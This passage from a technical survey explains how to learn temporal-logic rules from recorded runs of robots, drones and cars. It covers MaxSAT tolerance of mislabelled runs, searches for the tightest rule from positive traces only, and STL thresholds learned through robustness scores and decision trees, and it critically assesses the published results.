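Gaglione and colleagues let the rule misclassify a share of the runs, up to a limit κ. They use a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies every hard constraint and maximizes the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. The constraints on the syntax graph and the truth values stay hard. The correct verdict on each run becomes a soft constraint, with a weight of one divided by the number of runs. The algorithm raises n until the weight of the satisfied soft constraints reaches 1 − κ. With 100 runs and κ = 0.05, for example, the rule may misclassify up to five runs.

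The team tested this on 148 sets of synthetic traces with up to 15 steps each, and again after flipping up to 5 per cent of the labels in each set. Each attempt was limited to 15 minutes.

| Method | Unsolved, original labels | Unsolved, flipped labels | Average rule size, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SAT search | 36 | 124 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 40 | 2.54 |

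Tolerance makes the search faster and the rules shorter. Gaglione and colleagues do not report how often the rules matched the patterns behind the traces, so some of the short ones may have failed to capture those patterns. They also tried decision trees, which split the runs with one short rule and then split each part again. With the loosest settings, this method left only 38 of the 148 flipped sets unsolved, but the average rule size was 57.

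Rare failures are the bigger worry for vehicles. If four drives in a hundred end in a collision and κ is 0.05, a rule that is true of every possible drive is acceptable, even though it doesn't distinguish collisions from other drives. Gaglione and colleagues solved this problem in their decision trees by giving the positive and negative runs half of the total weight each, so that a rule that accepts everything has an error of 50 per cent. Their basic method also accepts such weights, which are probably worth using when failures are rare.

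Wrong feature values need a different remedy. The method of Fahim and colleagues accepts a rule if it correctly classifies some trace close to each recorded one. It can also tolerate a share of runs for which the rule classifies no nearby trace correctly. Any rule that fits the recorded traces also passes this looser test, so the shortest acceptable rule is never longer than the shortest rule that fits the recorded traces.

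Fahim and colleagues, for example, generated traces for an air-conditioning system from the rule G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), under which the air conditioning is on one step after a room is both hot and occupied. They then altered some values in the traces and required the learned rule to include both occupancy and the air conditioning. In three of four tests, the method returned G(AC → occupied), which means that whenever the air conditioning is on, someone is in the room. An air conditioner that never switches on satisfies this rule, even when the room is hot and occupied. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that the rule "flips the causal direction", but they still count it as closer to the original than what the other learners found.

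### What the robot R1 taught its engineers

Ghiorzi and colleagues tried their program on the delivery robot R1, using the twelve features for grasp, battery and position described earlier. They ran experiments in a two-dimensional simulation, in a three-dimensional simulation of a museum and on the real robot.

The two-dimensional simulation has no obstacles, and R1 always grasps the item, so the battery is the obvious source of failure. In the museum, the team first recorded successful runs with every passage open, then blocked one passage at a time and recorded the failures. They confirmed that the simulated results carried over to the real robot, which they also tested with a person who refused to hand over the item.

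| Setting | What went wrong | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional simulation | battery too low | F(¬(X_d1dd ∨ X_ddd1)) |
| Same runs, two location features disabled | battery too low | F(X_dd1d ∧ X(Y_1ddd ∧ (B_1dd ∨ B_d1d))) |
| Museum | way to the person blocked | F(Grasp) |
| Museum | way to the destination blocked | F(G X_d1dd) |
| Museum | way to the charging station blocked | F(G X_d1dd) |
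| Same runs, one location feature disabled | way to the charging station blocked | F(G(¬X_1ddd)) |
| Real robot | person refused to hand over the item | F(Grasp) |

The first rule for the battery task requires two digits of the x coordinate to be zero at some step, and does not involve the battery. Both digits are zero in four separate strips of floor, each a sixteenth of the room's width. According to Ghiorzi and colleagues, this condition roughly corresponds to the destination. They found the rule "slightly disappointing", disabled its two location features and ran the search again.

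The new search took about 32 seconds on a laptop, and its rule does include battery charge. At some step R1 must be in certain strips of floor, and after the next change in any feature it must be in the upper half of the y range with a battery level of at least 25 per cent. Ghiorzi and colleagues interpret this as entering the kitchen with enough charge to reach the destination. In one of the failed runs, R1 did enter the kitchen with too little charge. R1 may not need exactly 25 per cent, though. That is one of the few cutoffs that a rule can express briefly in binary digits, and if R1 needed 30 per cent, the same rule would still separate the runs as long as none had a level between the two.

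In the museum, F(Grasp) means that R1 grasps something at some point. Ghiorzi and colleagues read F(G X_d1dd) as "R1 has to enter the area around the destination and remain there". On a finite trace, however, the rule depends only on the last step, so a robot that arrives just before the recording stops also satisfies it.

### Does the shortest rule name the cause?

Ghiorzi and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the approach can find the root cause of a robot's failure. When they blocked the charging station, R1 could not recharge, its battery presumably ran out, and it never reached the destination. The learned rule describes the end of this chain. A run counts as a success if R1 carries the item to the destination, so "the run ends near the destination" comes close to repeating the label. This is also why the rule is so short, since the search minimises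 size and gives no extra weight to events earlier in the chain.

Different faults can also produce the same rule. Blocking the destination and blocking the charging station both gave F(G X_d1dd), and a blocked passage and an unhelpful person both gave F(Grasp). An engineer with only the rule could not tell the two faults in each pair apart. No rule could have included a blocked passage as a condition, because R1 had no feature for obstacles.

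F(Grasp) is still useful because it places the failure before R1 had the item in its hand, so an engineer can check the battery and the route to the destination later. But it is an incomplete diagnosis, and it would be far too weak as a requirement, since a robot that picks up the wrong object and then stands still satisfies it.

Disabling features that merely restate the outcome is a reasonable way to investigate further, but Ghiorzi and colleagues chose which ones to disable after seeing a rule they did not like, in an experiment where they already knew that the battery mattered. Twelve features can be switched on or off in 4,096 combinations, and someone who keeps trying until a rule looks right has a good chance of finding the cause they expected. In the charging-station test, the rule they found after disabling a feature still did not include the battery. It only required that the run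 not end in the half of the map where, by their account, the charging station lies. They inferred that R1 had been stuck at the closed passage until its charge ran out.

A safer method would be to decide before the search which features restate the outcome, ask for all the shortest rules, and test them on runs that the search has not used. Ghiorzi and colleagues report no such test. Even a rule that passed could describe a symptom that reliably accompanies the failure, like the missing grasp. Establishing a cause requires changing the suspected factor and running the robot again. The R1 team did this when they recorded runs with the passages open and then with one closed. That comparison identifies the blocked passage as the cause, and they could have made it without learning any rule.

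## The tightest short rule when every recorded run is acceptable

The engineers of the delivery robot R1 could easily record failures by closing a passage and letting the robot get stuck. With a self-driving car, recording a failure might mean hitting a pedestrian. Roadworthy vehicles also rarely crash, so even a large log may not contain a crash. Roy and colleagues add that an outsider who can only watch a closed system never sees behavior the system cannot produce. They therefore learn rules from positive runs alone, a task called one-class classification in machine learning.

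These reasons apply better to cars than to the paper's test case, a simulated drone, which could have crashed without doing any real damage. Someone would still have to label the simulated flights, though, and decide, for example, whether a flight failed if the drone wandered off course and then landed safely.

### Why positive runs do not settle the rule

With only positive runs, the shortest rule that fits the log is useless. The formula "true" has size one and every trace satisfies it, so a search for the shortest rule would return it whatever the log contained. A rule that lists the recorded traces and forbids everything else also fits the log, but it would reject a new flight that turned one step later than any flight on record. Useful rules lie between these two, and a positive trace can never show that a rule is too loose.

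E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that some classes of rules can't be learned from acceptable traces alone. In Gold's setting, a learner receives an endless list of traces that eventually includes every trace the true rule allows and never includes any other. The learner guesses a rule after each trace, and it succeeds if its guess is right from some point on and never changes again. As *Inductive Inference and Language Learning* states the theorem, no learner can succeed for every language (set of traces) in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

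The LTLf rules define such a class. For any finite set of traces, some rule allows exactly that set by listing it, and "true" allows infinitely many traces. Suppose a learner succeeds on every finite set. We show it one trace repeatedly until it outputs a rule that allows only that trace. Then we add a second trace and repeat both until it outputs a rule for exactly those two, and we continue this way through all possible traces. Every trace eventually appears, so the right answer is "true", but the learner changes its output infinitely often. A learner that outputs "true" early fails when the right rule is narrower, because no positive trace can contradict "true".

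Even when the log contains negative runs, the choice of a rule always depends partly on a preference that the person running the search brings to the data. In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) show that a finite set of labelled finite traces can leave only one possible rule, not counting equivalent formulas, only in fragments of the logic with rather little expressive power. For example, no finite log can separate F glide from every rule of the form "the drone glides within the first k steps". A flight that first glides at step 1,001 rules out k = 1,000 but not k = 2,000.

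### A size limit and the tightest rule

The preference that Roy and colleagues use comes from research on automata. In 2018 Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko proposed limiting the number of states and then looking for an automaton that accepts as little as possible beyond the recorded traces. Roy and colleagues do the same for LTLf formulas. Given a set of positive traces and a size limit n, they look for a rule φ that meets three conditions:

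1. Every positive trace satisfies φ.
2. The size of φ is at most n.
3. No other rule that meets the first two conditions is strictly tighter than φ.

A rule φ′ is at least as tight as φ if it implies φ, meaning that every finite trace that satisfies φ′ also satisfies φ. It is strictly tighter if φ also allows at least one trace that φ′ forbids. A rule that meets all three conditions is a tightest rule for the log and the size limit. The third condition excludes "true" whenever a more informative rule fits, and the second usually keeps the rule too short to list the whole log.

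The glide rule (F glide) → (G glide) allows far fewer six-step traces than the yaw rule G(yaw change → roll change), but it is not tighter, because it does not imply the yaw rule. A flight that glides throughout and yaws without rolling satisfies the glide rule but breaks the yaw rule. The yaw rule does not imply the glide rule either, since a flight that switches to gliding halfway and never yaws satisfies the yaw rule but breaks the glide rule. Both can therefore be tightest rules for the same log.

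Gold's theorem also doesn't apply when rule size has a fixed limit, because a fixed list of features then gives only finitely many different rules. Suppose the true rule is within the limit and every trace it allows eventually appears in the log. Each rule that forbids one of those traces is eliminated when the trace appears. The remaining rules allow everything the true rule allows, so the true rule is the tightest of them. But nobody knows the right limit in advance or can tell from a log whether it already contains enough traces. Roy and colleagues concede that the automata method "cannot overcome the theoretical difficulties" that Gold found, but they value its output as a concise description of the recorded traces, which is also a sensible way to read a formula learned under a size limit.

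Some alternatives to tightness use more knowledge about the system. As Roy and colleagues describe, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz looked for short LTL formulas that distinguish demonstrations from random behaviour generated from a model of the system. Glen Chou and colleagues assumed that the system was optimising some objective. Someone with only a log has no such model and cannot check such an assumption, so tightness is easier to apply. But the comparison with random behaviour has the advantage over tightness that it discards any rule physics forces every flight to obey, because random flights obey it too.

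### Two flights and four size limits

A small example shows how much the limit matters. Suppose the log contains two three-step flights and the only feature is g, for "glide". The drone glides throughout the first flight and never glides in the second, so the traces are 111 and 000. The table gives the tightest rules when we compare formulas only on the eight possible three-step traces.

| Size limit | Tightest rule | Three-step traces that it allows |
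|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | true | all eight |
| 3 | g → G g | 000, 001, 010, 011, 111 |
| 3 | F g → g | 000, 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 4 | F g → G g | 000, 111 |

Two rules of size three tie for tightest. The first, g → G g, means that a drone that glides at the first step glides throughout. It allows 001, a flight in which gliding starts late. The second, F g → g, means that a drone that glides at any point is already gliding at the first step. It forbids 001 but allows 100, a flight in which gliding stops early. Each rule allows five traces and neither implies the other, so tightness can't be used to choose between them. The algorithms of Roy and colleagues return only one tightest rule, so an engineer who receives g → G g has no way of knowing that F g → g is equally tight.

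When the size limit is raised to four for the same log, F g → G g replaces both size-three rules. It allows exactly the traces that satisfy both, and the engineer now learns that a flight either glides the whole way or never glides.

If we compare formulas on traces of every length, as the definition requires, more rules qualify. At size three, for instance, g → X g is then also a tightest rule, because it forbids the one-step trace 1, which g → G g allows. And a limit of 10 leaves room for this formula:

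(F g → G g) ∧ X X ¬X true

The second part is true only of traces with exactly three steps. The whole formula allows only the traces 111 and 000, so the tightest rule is just a list of the data. The drone study also used a limit of 10, but its log had 10,000 traces rather than two. A suitable limit therefore depends on how varied the log is, and it seems wiser to try several limits and compare the answers than to trust one.

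### Searching with invented failures

Roy and colleagues give two algorithms for finding a tightest rule. Both use Neider and Gavran's method of translating the search for a formula into constraints for a solver, and both generate negative traces as they run to steer the solver away from formulas that cannot help.

The semi-symbolic algorithm keeps a current rule φ, which starts as "true", and a set of invented negative traces, which starts empty. It then repeats these steps:

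1. It asks the solver for a new guess φ′ within the size limit. The guess must be true of every positive trace and false of every invented one. There must also be some trace that φ allows and φ′ forbids, and the solver has to construct this trace along with the formula.
2. If φ′ implies φ, then φ′ is strictly tighter and becomes the current rule.
3. If φ′ does not imply φ, the algorithm finds a trace that φ′ allows and φ forbids and adds it to the invented negative traces.
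4. When the solver can find no further guess, the algorithm returns the current rule.

To test implication, the algorithm converts the two formulas into automata and searches for a trace on which they differ. The search also produces the invented trace for step 3.

On the two glide traces, with a size limit of four and comparing three-step traces only, the search could go like this:

| Round | Current rule | Solver's guess | Result |
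|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | g → G g | The guess becomes the current rule. |
| 2 | g → G g | F g → g | The guess does not imply the current rule, so 100 becomes an invented negative trace. |
| 3 | g → G g | F g → G g | The guess becomes the current rule. |
| 4 | F g → G g | none | The search ends. |

In round 2, the guess F g → g meets the solver's conditions because it forbids 001, which the current rule allows. But it is not tighter than the current rule, because it also allows 100, which the current rule forbids. Adding 100 to the negative traces prevents the solver from returning F g → g again, or any other rule that allows 100. This rules out no strictly tighter rule, since such a rule must forbid everything the current one forbids. For the same reason, the final answer is a tightest rule within the limit. If a strictly tighter one existed there, it would meet all the solver's conditions,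 and the search would not have ended.

The 2022 paper describes step 3 backwards. As written, the step adds a trace that the current rule allows and the guess forbids. The guess is already false on that trace, so the solver could return the same guess forever. Roy corrected this in the 2024 thesis.

The counterexample-guided algorithm asks less of the solver. A guess only has to fit the positive traces, reject the invented ones and not be on a list of discarded formulas. The algorithm then compares the guess with the current rule, and there are three possibilities:

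- If the two are equivalent, it adds the guess to the discarded formulas.
- If the guess is strictly tighter, it becomes the current rule. The algorithm adds a trace that the old rule allowed and the new one forbids, so the old rule cannot come back.
- Otherwise, the algorithm adds a trace that the guess allows and the current rule forbids.

The pseudocode in both the paper and the thesis swaps the traces in the last two cases, but the accompanying text describes them correctly.

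This method can waste many rounds on formulas that don't improve the rule. For example, ¬g ∨ G g and g → G g are equivalent, and the algorithm has to discard such variants one at a time. The semi-symbolic solver never returns an equivalent formula, because every guess must forbid something that the current rule allows.

The search treats the invented traces as failures, although nobody has judged them to be bad. The trace 100 describes a drone that glides and then starts its engine, which may be safe. An invented trace may even be physically impossible, since the algorithms don't take the physics of flight into account. A tightest rule can therefore use part of its limited size to forbid things that could never happen.

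Roy and colleagues also tried a fully symbolic version that uses no invented traces. Instead, the solver has to guarantee that every trace satisfying the guess also satisfies the current rule. This version was several orders of magnitude slower than the semi-symbolic one, and on the drone data it timed out even with a size limit of one. The same idea is practical for automata, because comparing two automata takes far less computation. On 28 random automata, the symbolic search needed on average 0.14 times as many rounds as Avellaneda and Petrenko's counterexample-guided method, but took on average 1.09 times as long.

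### What the horizon K gives up

In step 1 of the semi-symbolic algorithm, the solver constructs a trace on which the two rules differ. It needs variables for every step of that trace, so it needs a maximum length, the horizon K. If K is too small, the solver can miss a difference that appears only in longer traces.

A safe value exists. A formula of size n has an equivalent automaton with at most about 2^(2ⁿ) states. Two different automata with m states each must differ on some trace of at most m² steps, because a longer one would visit the same pair of states twice and could lose the loop in between. Together, these facts give

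K = 2^(2ⁿ⁺¹)

The worst-case length is 16 steps for formulas of size one, about 4.3 billion for size four, and a 617-digit number for size 10, the limit in the experiments. But small formulas often differ on very short traces. For example, a two-step trace is enough to tell F g → G g from either of the size-three rules.

Roy and colleagues set K to 8 in their experiments. They state that the semi-symbolic algorithm then no longer solves the problem as defined, but say that it "produced good enough formulas in practice". The returned rule still fits every positive trace and respects the size limit, because the horizon does not affect those conditions. However, the rule is no longer guaranteed to be the tightest, since the search may end while a tighter one is still available. For example, if no recorded flight glides at step 9, the formula ¬XXXXXXXX g, which has size 10, fits every flight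 and is strictly tighter than "true". But it forbids only traces of nine steps or more, so a solver limited to eight steps cannot distinguish it from "true".

That particular rule is unimportant, but the published drone formulas may not be the tightest available. The counterexample-guided algorithm has no horizon because it compares whole automata, and it keeps the guarantee provided it finishes.

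### Recovering patterns that the researchers already knew

Roy and colleagues first tested the two algorithms on 12 formulas, ranging from G p to long disjunctions, based on a catalogue of common specification patterns. For each one, they generated 10,000 positive traces of ten steps and ran both algorithms with a size limit of 10 and a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

The semi-symbolic algorithm was on average 173.9 per cent faster than the counterexample-guided algorithm, or about 2.7 times as fast. In five of the 12 cases, it learned a rule that implied the known pattern and so was at least as specific. The counterexample-guided algorithm did this in three cases. The semi-symbolic algorithm did better even though only the other has a guarantee, probably because it got further before time ran out.

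Even a perfect search can return a tightest rule that does not imply the truth, so five out of 12 is a better result than it sounds. The definition only ensures that no fitting rule within the limit is strictly tighter than the answer. In the glide example, if the truth were g → G g and the search returned F g → g, the answer would be a tightest rule that neither implies the truth nor follows from it. The test traces make such results more likely because they all have ten steps. The rule "the trace has at least ten steps", which takes nine copies of X and has size 10, therefore fits every sample but implies none of the 12 patterns. Two of the patterns, with sizes 17 and 19, were also too large for the search to return as written.

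But the five successes may be less impressive than they look, because a rule that implies the pattern may be stricter than the pattern and wrongly forbid behaviour that the pattern allows. Roy and colleagues do not report how many of the learned rules were equivalent to the pattern, or what the rules looked like in the remaining cases. The test therefore shows that the semi-symbolic algorithm is faster, but it is much weaker evidence that a learned rule matches the real pattern behind the data.

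### The drone rules

The drone data came from Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The 10,000 traces were in three groups. The size limit was again 10 and K was 8, but each search now had 3,600 seconds.

Two shortcuts from Avellaneda and Petrenko made a log this large manageable. The algorithms start with rules of size one and increase the size step by step up to the limit. They also start without any positive traces. Whenever recorded traces violate a candidate rule, the algorithms add one of those traces to the constraints, preferably the shortest. The solver may therefore never need most of the 10,000 traces, although the final rule must still fit them all.

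The semi-symbolic algorithm was on average 260.73 per cent faster than the counterexample-guided one, or about 3.6 times as fast. The paper gives two of the learned rules as examples, the yaw rule and the glide rule. According to Gaglione and colleagues, the glide rule took 36 seconds. Roy's thesis repeats these two and adds two more:

- G((F target reached) → target reached), which in Roy's English version means that a drone able to get to its target eventually is at the target
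- G(low battery → G low battery), which means that a low battery stays low

The battery rule is true of any aircraft that cannot recharge in flight, whatever its controller does. It could be useful for checking the simulator, but not for understanding the strategy the drone had learned.

The target rule is stranger than its English version suggests. It requires that if the drone is at the target at any later step, it is already there now. "Target reached" can therefore change from true to false during a flight but never from false to true, so in the flights this rule describes, no drone that was away from its target ever got there. That would be odd for trained controllers, unless the recordings began at the target or stopped before the drone arrived. The feature may also be mislabeled. The thesis writes it as x₀, but in the 2022 paper x₀ stands for "low battery", and the rule would then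 mean that the battery never becomes low in the middle of a flight.

All four rules have size four, which is well below the limit of 10. If the yaw and glide rules both describe the whole dataset, as Gaglione and colleagues report of the learned formulas, then so does this one:

G(yaw change → roll change) ∧ ((F glide) → (G glide))

Joining the two published rules with "and" gives a rule of size nine, which is within the limit of 10 and strictly tighter than either rule alone. It allows only about 0.6 per cent of the possible six-step traces with four features. Neither published rule can therefore be a tightest description of the drone's behaviour within that limit. At best they are tightest for a smaller limit, perhaps four, which the algorithms try before reaching 10. This does not make them wrong, and two short rules are easier to read than one long one. A limit of 17 would have had room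 for all four rules in a single formula.

It is hard to judge the rules further, because the publications describe the data so briefly. Besides the thresholds and the sampling rate, the following details are missing from the paper, the conference version by Roy and colleagues, the thesis and the overview by Gaglione and colleagues:

- the type of aircraft and the simulator
- the full list of features, of which the publications name only five
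- the length of the traces, and how many of the 10,000 are different from one another
- the number of flights in each group
- how many rules the algorithms learned, and which group each published rule came from
- how often the drone turned, glided or ran low on battery
- whether the rules hold for any flights that the algorithms did not learn from

What the yaw rule describes depends on the type of aircraft. A fixed-wing aircraft normally banks to turn, so the rule would mostly describe aerodynamics. A quadcopter can turn on the spot without rolling, so the same formula would describe a choice its controller made. The feature "glide" suggests a fixed-wing aircraft, but the publications do not confirm this. A log without turns would satisfy the rule vacuously, and the rule would need many turns to have much statistical support.

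## Rules with learned thresholds and time limits

The two drone rules that Roy and colleagues published contain no numbers. Someone had already decided how many degrees count as a yaw change, and LTL measures time only in steps. A rule about keeping a safe distance needs both a distance threshold and a time limit, as in "when the car ahead brakes, the gap stays at 10 metres or more for the next 2 seconds". An engineer could define "gap of at least 10 metres" as a feature by hand, but then the algorithm couldn't learn a threshold of 11 metres, even if that described the data better.

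Signal temporal logic (STL) puts these numbers into the formula itself, where an algorithm can adjust them. It describes signals, which are quantities that vary over time, and its operators carry time intervals. If "decel" is the deceleration of the car ahead and 2 m/s² or more counts as braking, the distance rule for a four-second run is

G[0,2](decel ≥ 2 → G[0,2](gap ≥ 10))

The inner G covers the 2 seconds after each moment of braking. The outer G covers braking only in the first 2 seconds of the run, because later braking would leave too little of the recording to check.

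### From true or false to a margin

Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, in *TeLEx*, build STL formulas from these parts:

φ ::= f(x) ≥ c | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ ∨ ψ | F[a,b] φ | G[a,b] φ | φ U[a,b] ψ

Here x stands for the signal values at one moment, f turns them into a single number, c is a threshold, and a and b are times. The comparison f(x) ≥ c replaces the feature of LTL. At time t, the new parts work as follows:

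- f(x) ≥ c is true if the value of f at time t is at least c.
- F[a,b] φ is true if φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b.
- G[a,b] φ is true if φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ is true if ψ is true at some time t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t up to but not including t′.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. Since the intervals are in seconds, "within 2 seconds" means the same whether a log has 1 reading per second or 50. Jha and colleagues assume that each value holds until the next reading.

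STL formulas also have a robustness score, which is the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks them:

- The score of f(x) ≥ c is f(x) − c.
- The score of ¬φ is minus the score of φ.
- φ ∧ ψ takes the smaller of the two scores, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- G[a,b] φ takes the smallest score of φ in the interval, and F[a,b] φ the largest.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ, each possible t′ gets the smaller of ψ's score at t′ and φ's lowest score before t′. The formula takes the largest of these values.

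A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it does not. The table shows the scores for the distance rule on an invented run with five readings. An implication A → B is equivalent to (¬A) ∨ B, so its score is the larger of the values in the two columns before it.

| Second | Gap (m) | Decel (m/s²) | "Not braking": 2 − decel | Smallest gap in the next 2 s, minus 10 | Implication |
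|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 0 | | | |
| 4 | 14 | 0 | | | |

The outer G takes the smallest entry in the last column, so the run satisfies the rule with a robustness of 1.5, meaning the car came within 1.5 metres of breaking it. In the doctoral thesis *Learning temporal logic formulae from data* (2020), Bombara cites a guarantee that another run also satisfies the rule if every signal always stays less than 1.5 away from its value in this run. A sensor error of one metre therefore can't change whether the rule is satisfied. The robot R1's two runs past the pillar had identical traces, but their robustness for the formula "x ≥ 3" differs, at 0.02 and 0.60.

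The score is less informative when a rule mixes units. Suppose the last gap in the table were 9 metres. The implication at second 2 would then score 1, because the gap margin is −1 and the "not braking" margin is 1. The whole rule would also score 1, but that would be the 1 m/s² by which the car ahead fell short of braking. Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, give the example of a robot that must keep 2,000 millimetres from a wall in a room of at least 18 degrees. A score of −20 could mean that the robot is 20 millimetres too close or that the room is 20 degrees too cold.

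### Fitting the numbers in a template

A program cannot try every STL formula of a given size, because even one comparison has infinitely many possible thresholds. The simplest solution is for an engineer to write a template, which is a formula with blanks for the numbers, and let an optimisation program fill them in. Jin and colleagues mined their engine-controller requirements this way. They had a simulator, so they could also search for runs that violated each candidate formula and correct its numbers.

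The template G[0,2](decel ≥ 2 → G[0,τ](gap ≥ c)) leaves the time limit τ and the distance threshold c to be learned. The car ahead brakes only at second 1 of the invented run, so the largest threshold that fits is 16 metres for τ = 0, 13 metres for τ = 1 and 11.5 metres for τ = 2. None of these rules implies another. A longer time limit either lowers the largest threshold that fits or leaves it unchanged. The run gives no reason to prefer one combination, so someone has to decide whether the time limit or the distance matters more.

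Failed runs narrow the choice of threshold, but usually to a range of values. Mell, Bastani and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples*, illustrate with two tiny trajectories. A car with speeds of 0.5 and then 0.8 is a positive example, and one with speeds of 0.9 and then 0.6 is a negative example. The query "speed at least θ₁, then speed at least θ₂" matches the positive example if θ₁ is at most 0.5 and θ₂ is at most 0.8. To also reject the negative example, θ₂ must be above 0.6. Any θ₂ above 0.6 and up to 0.8 works, so a reported value of 0.7 would be partly arbitrary.

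Quivr finds such threshold ranges efficiently because raising a threshold can only turn a match into a non-match. If a query fails to match a positive example at certain thresholds, it also fails at all higher ones, so Quivr discards those together. It directly computes the threshold values at which each example changes from a match to a non-match, which made it 5.0 times as fast as the best earlier way of pruning the search. Quivr also fills in the structure of the query, and it can prompt the user to label more trajectories when several queries fit.

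Mell and colleagues tested Quivr on 17 tasks. The driving tasks used video of real roads from fixed traffic cameras, and the others included mouse behaviour and one synthetic task. They report accurate queries for every task and substantially better accuracy than neural networks. The query language is close to STL, but a condition can apply to a whole stretch of a trajectory. One query finds a car A that turns into a lane behind another car B:

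(InLane1(A) ; Any ; InLane2(A)) ∧ InLane2(B)

The semicolon means "followed by". The query contains no learned number, and it's easy to read because somebody drew the lanes on the camera image by hand. In the team's experience, tuning the numbers in a query can otherwise take an expert up to an hour.

### Growing a tree of simple formulas

Bombara, working with Calin Belta at Boston University, needs labelled runs but no template for the whole rule. The method grows a decision tree, in which each node asks whether a run satisfies a short STL formula such as G[a,b](x ≤ c) or F[a,b](x > c). The algorithm works as follows:

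1. At the top node, it tries each kind of short formula on each signal and looks for the a, b and c that best separate positive from negative runs.
2. It sends the runs that satisfy the chosen formula down one branch and the rest down the other.
3. It repeats this on each branch, and stops when nearly all the runs there have the same label or the tree has reached its maximum depth.
4. It gives each end of the tree, called a leaf, the label of most of its runs.

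One measure of a split's quality is how much it reduces the share of runs that a majority vote would get wrong. Suppose a node holds 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative runs, so a majority vote gets half of them wrong. If a formula is true of 900 positive and 100 negative runs, each branch has an error of 10 per cent, and the gain is 40 percentage points. Bombara also uses a version that gives more weight to runs that satisfy or violate the formula by a larger robustness margin.

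To turn the tree into one formula, the algorithm follows every path to a positive leaf. It joins the formulas along each path with "and", negating those that are false on that path, and then joins the paths with "or". It optimises only three numbers at each node, however long the final formula becomes. But it never revisits an earlier choice, so unlike Neider and Gavran's search, it doesn't guarantee the smallest rule.

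The main test used 2,000 simulated vessel trajectories near a harbour. Half of the vessels headed for the harbour normally. Another 500 went to an island first, as human traffickers might, and 500 approached other vessels and turned back to sea, as terrorists might. In one version the average error on vessels held back from the learning was 0.4 per cent. A formula from this version reads

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ ((φ₃ ∧ φ₄ ∧ φ₅) ∨ (¬φ₃ ∧ φ₆)))

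where x and y are the vessel's coordinates and

- φ₁ = G[224,280](x ≤ 18)
- φ₂ = G[14.2,125](y > 22)
- φ₃ = F[109,277](y > 30.6)
- φ₄ = G[279,293](x ≤ 19.2)
- φ₅ = F[77.8,107](x > 41)
- φ₆ = F[258,283](x ≤ 29.5)

The first bracket makes sense: a normal vessel is near the harbour towards the end and keeps away from the island earlier. The rest is much harder to follow, but it may still be useful. The second half of a similar formula in another version led Bombara to notice that some "normal" vessels stopped just after the passage and never reached the harbour, which was difficult to see in a plot of the trajectories.

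A tree with one formula and three numbers had an error of about 19 per cent on the training data. The error fell to 1.3 per cent at a depth of three and 0.6 per cent at a depth of five, but a tree of depth five can have up to 31 formulas and 93 numbers.

In *Classification of Time-Series Data Using Boosted Decision Trees*, Aasi, Vasile and colleagues (2021) say that existing methods are either inaccurate or produce long, complicated formulas. They shorten trees by merging neighbouring nodes, so that two "always" conditions become one with a shared time interval. They also train several small trees in turn, each time giving more weight to the runs that earlier trees got wrong. They then classify runs by a weighted vote in which more accurate trees count for more. On the same simulated vessels, the test error was 0.95 per cent with one tree, zero with three and 0.05 per cent with six, which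 took 86 minutes to train.

To turn the trees' vote into a formula, Aasi and colleagues join the trees' formulas with "and" and attach weights that don't affect whether the result is true. If two of three equally weighted trees accept a vessel, the vote calls it normal, but the joint formula is false. An engineer who uses the formula in a monitor could therefore get different verdicts from those used to calculate the reported error rate. This mismatch doesn't arise when one tree classifies all the training runs correctly, because the method then returns that tree alone.

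### Fitting successful runs tightly

TeLEx, the tool that Jha and colleagues introduced in 2017, fills in templates from positive runs alone, which brings back the problem of rules that are too loose. Choosing the numbers that give the highest robustness makes the problem worse, because looser rules score higher. In the 2 seconds after the braking on the invented run, "gap ≥ 10" has a margin of 1.5 metres, "gap ≥ 0" has a margin of 11.5 metres, and "gap ≥ −100" has a margin of 111.5 metres.

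Bringing robustness as close to zero as possible is better but has two drawbacks. A threshold of 11.51 metres scores −0.01, which is very close to zero, but the run violates it. The distance from zero also has a sharp corner at exactly the best value, which is awkward for optimisation methods that follow the slope of a function. TeLEx therefore converts the robustness r of each comparison into a tightness score:

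1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

The setting β is at least 1 and controls how sharp the peak is. For a single gap reading of 11.5 metres and β = 10, the scores are:

| Threshold c (m) | Robustness r | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | −1 | −2.72 |
| 11.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.26 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 10.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 11.5 | 0.09 |

The score is negative when the run violates the comparison. It peaks just inside the limit and then falls as the threshold gets looser. A larger β moves the peak closer to the limit. For a whole formula, TeLEx combines the scores by taking the smallest or largest, as before. Under G, a single violation makes the result negative, and readings far from the threshold lower it. For the gaps of 16, 13 and 11.5 metres at seconds 1 to 3, the best threshold with β = 10 is about 11.48 metres.

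TeLEx corrects for time limits separately, because "always" (G) is stricter over a longer interval and "eventually" (F) is stricter over a shorter one. It multiplies the score of G by 2/(1 + e^(−γ(b−a+1))), which grows with the length of the interval, and the score of F by 2/(1 + e^(γ(b−a+1))), which shrinks. The setting γ determines how much tight time limits count compared with tight thresholds. In the distance template, the preference between 16 metres at once and 11.5 metres for 2 seconds therefore depends partly on settings that an engineer chose.

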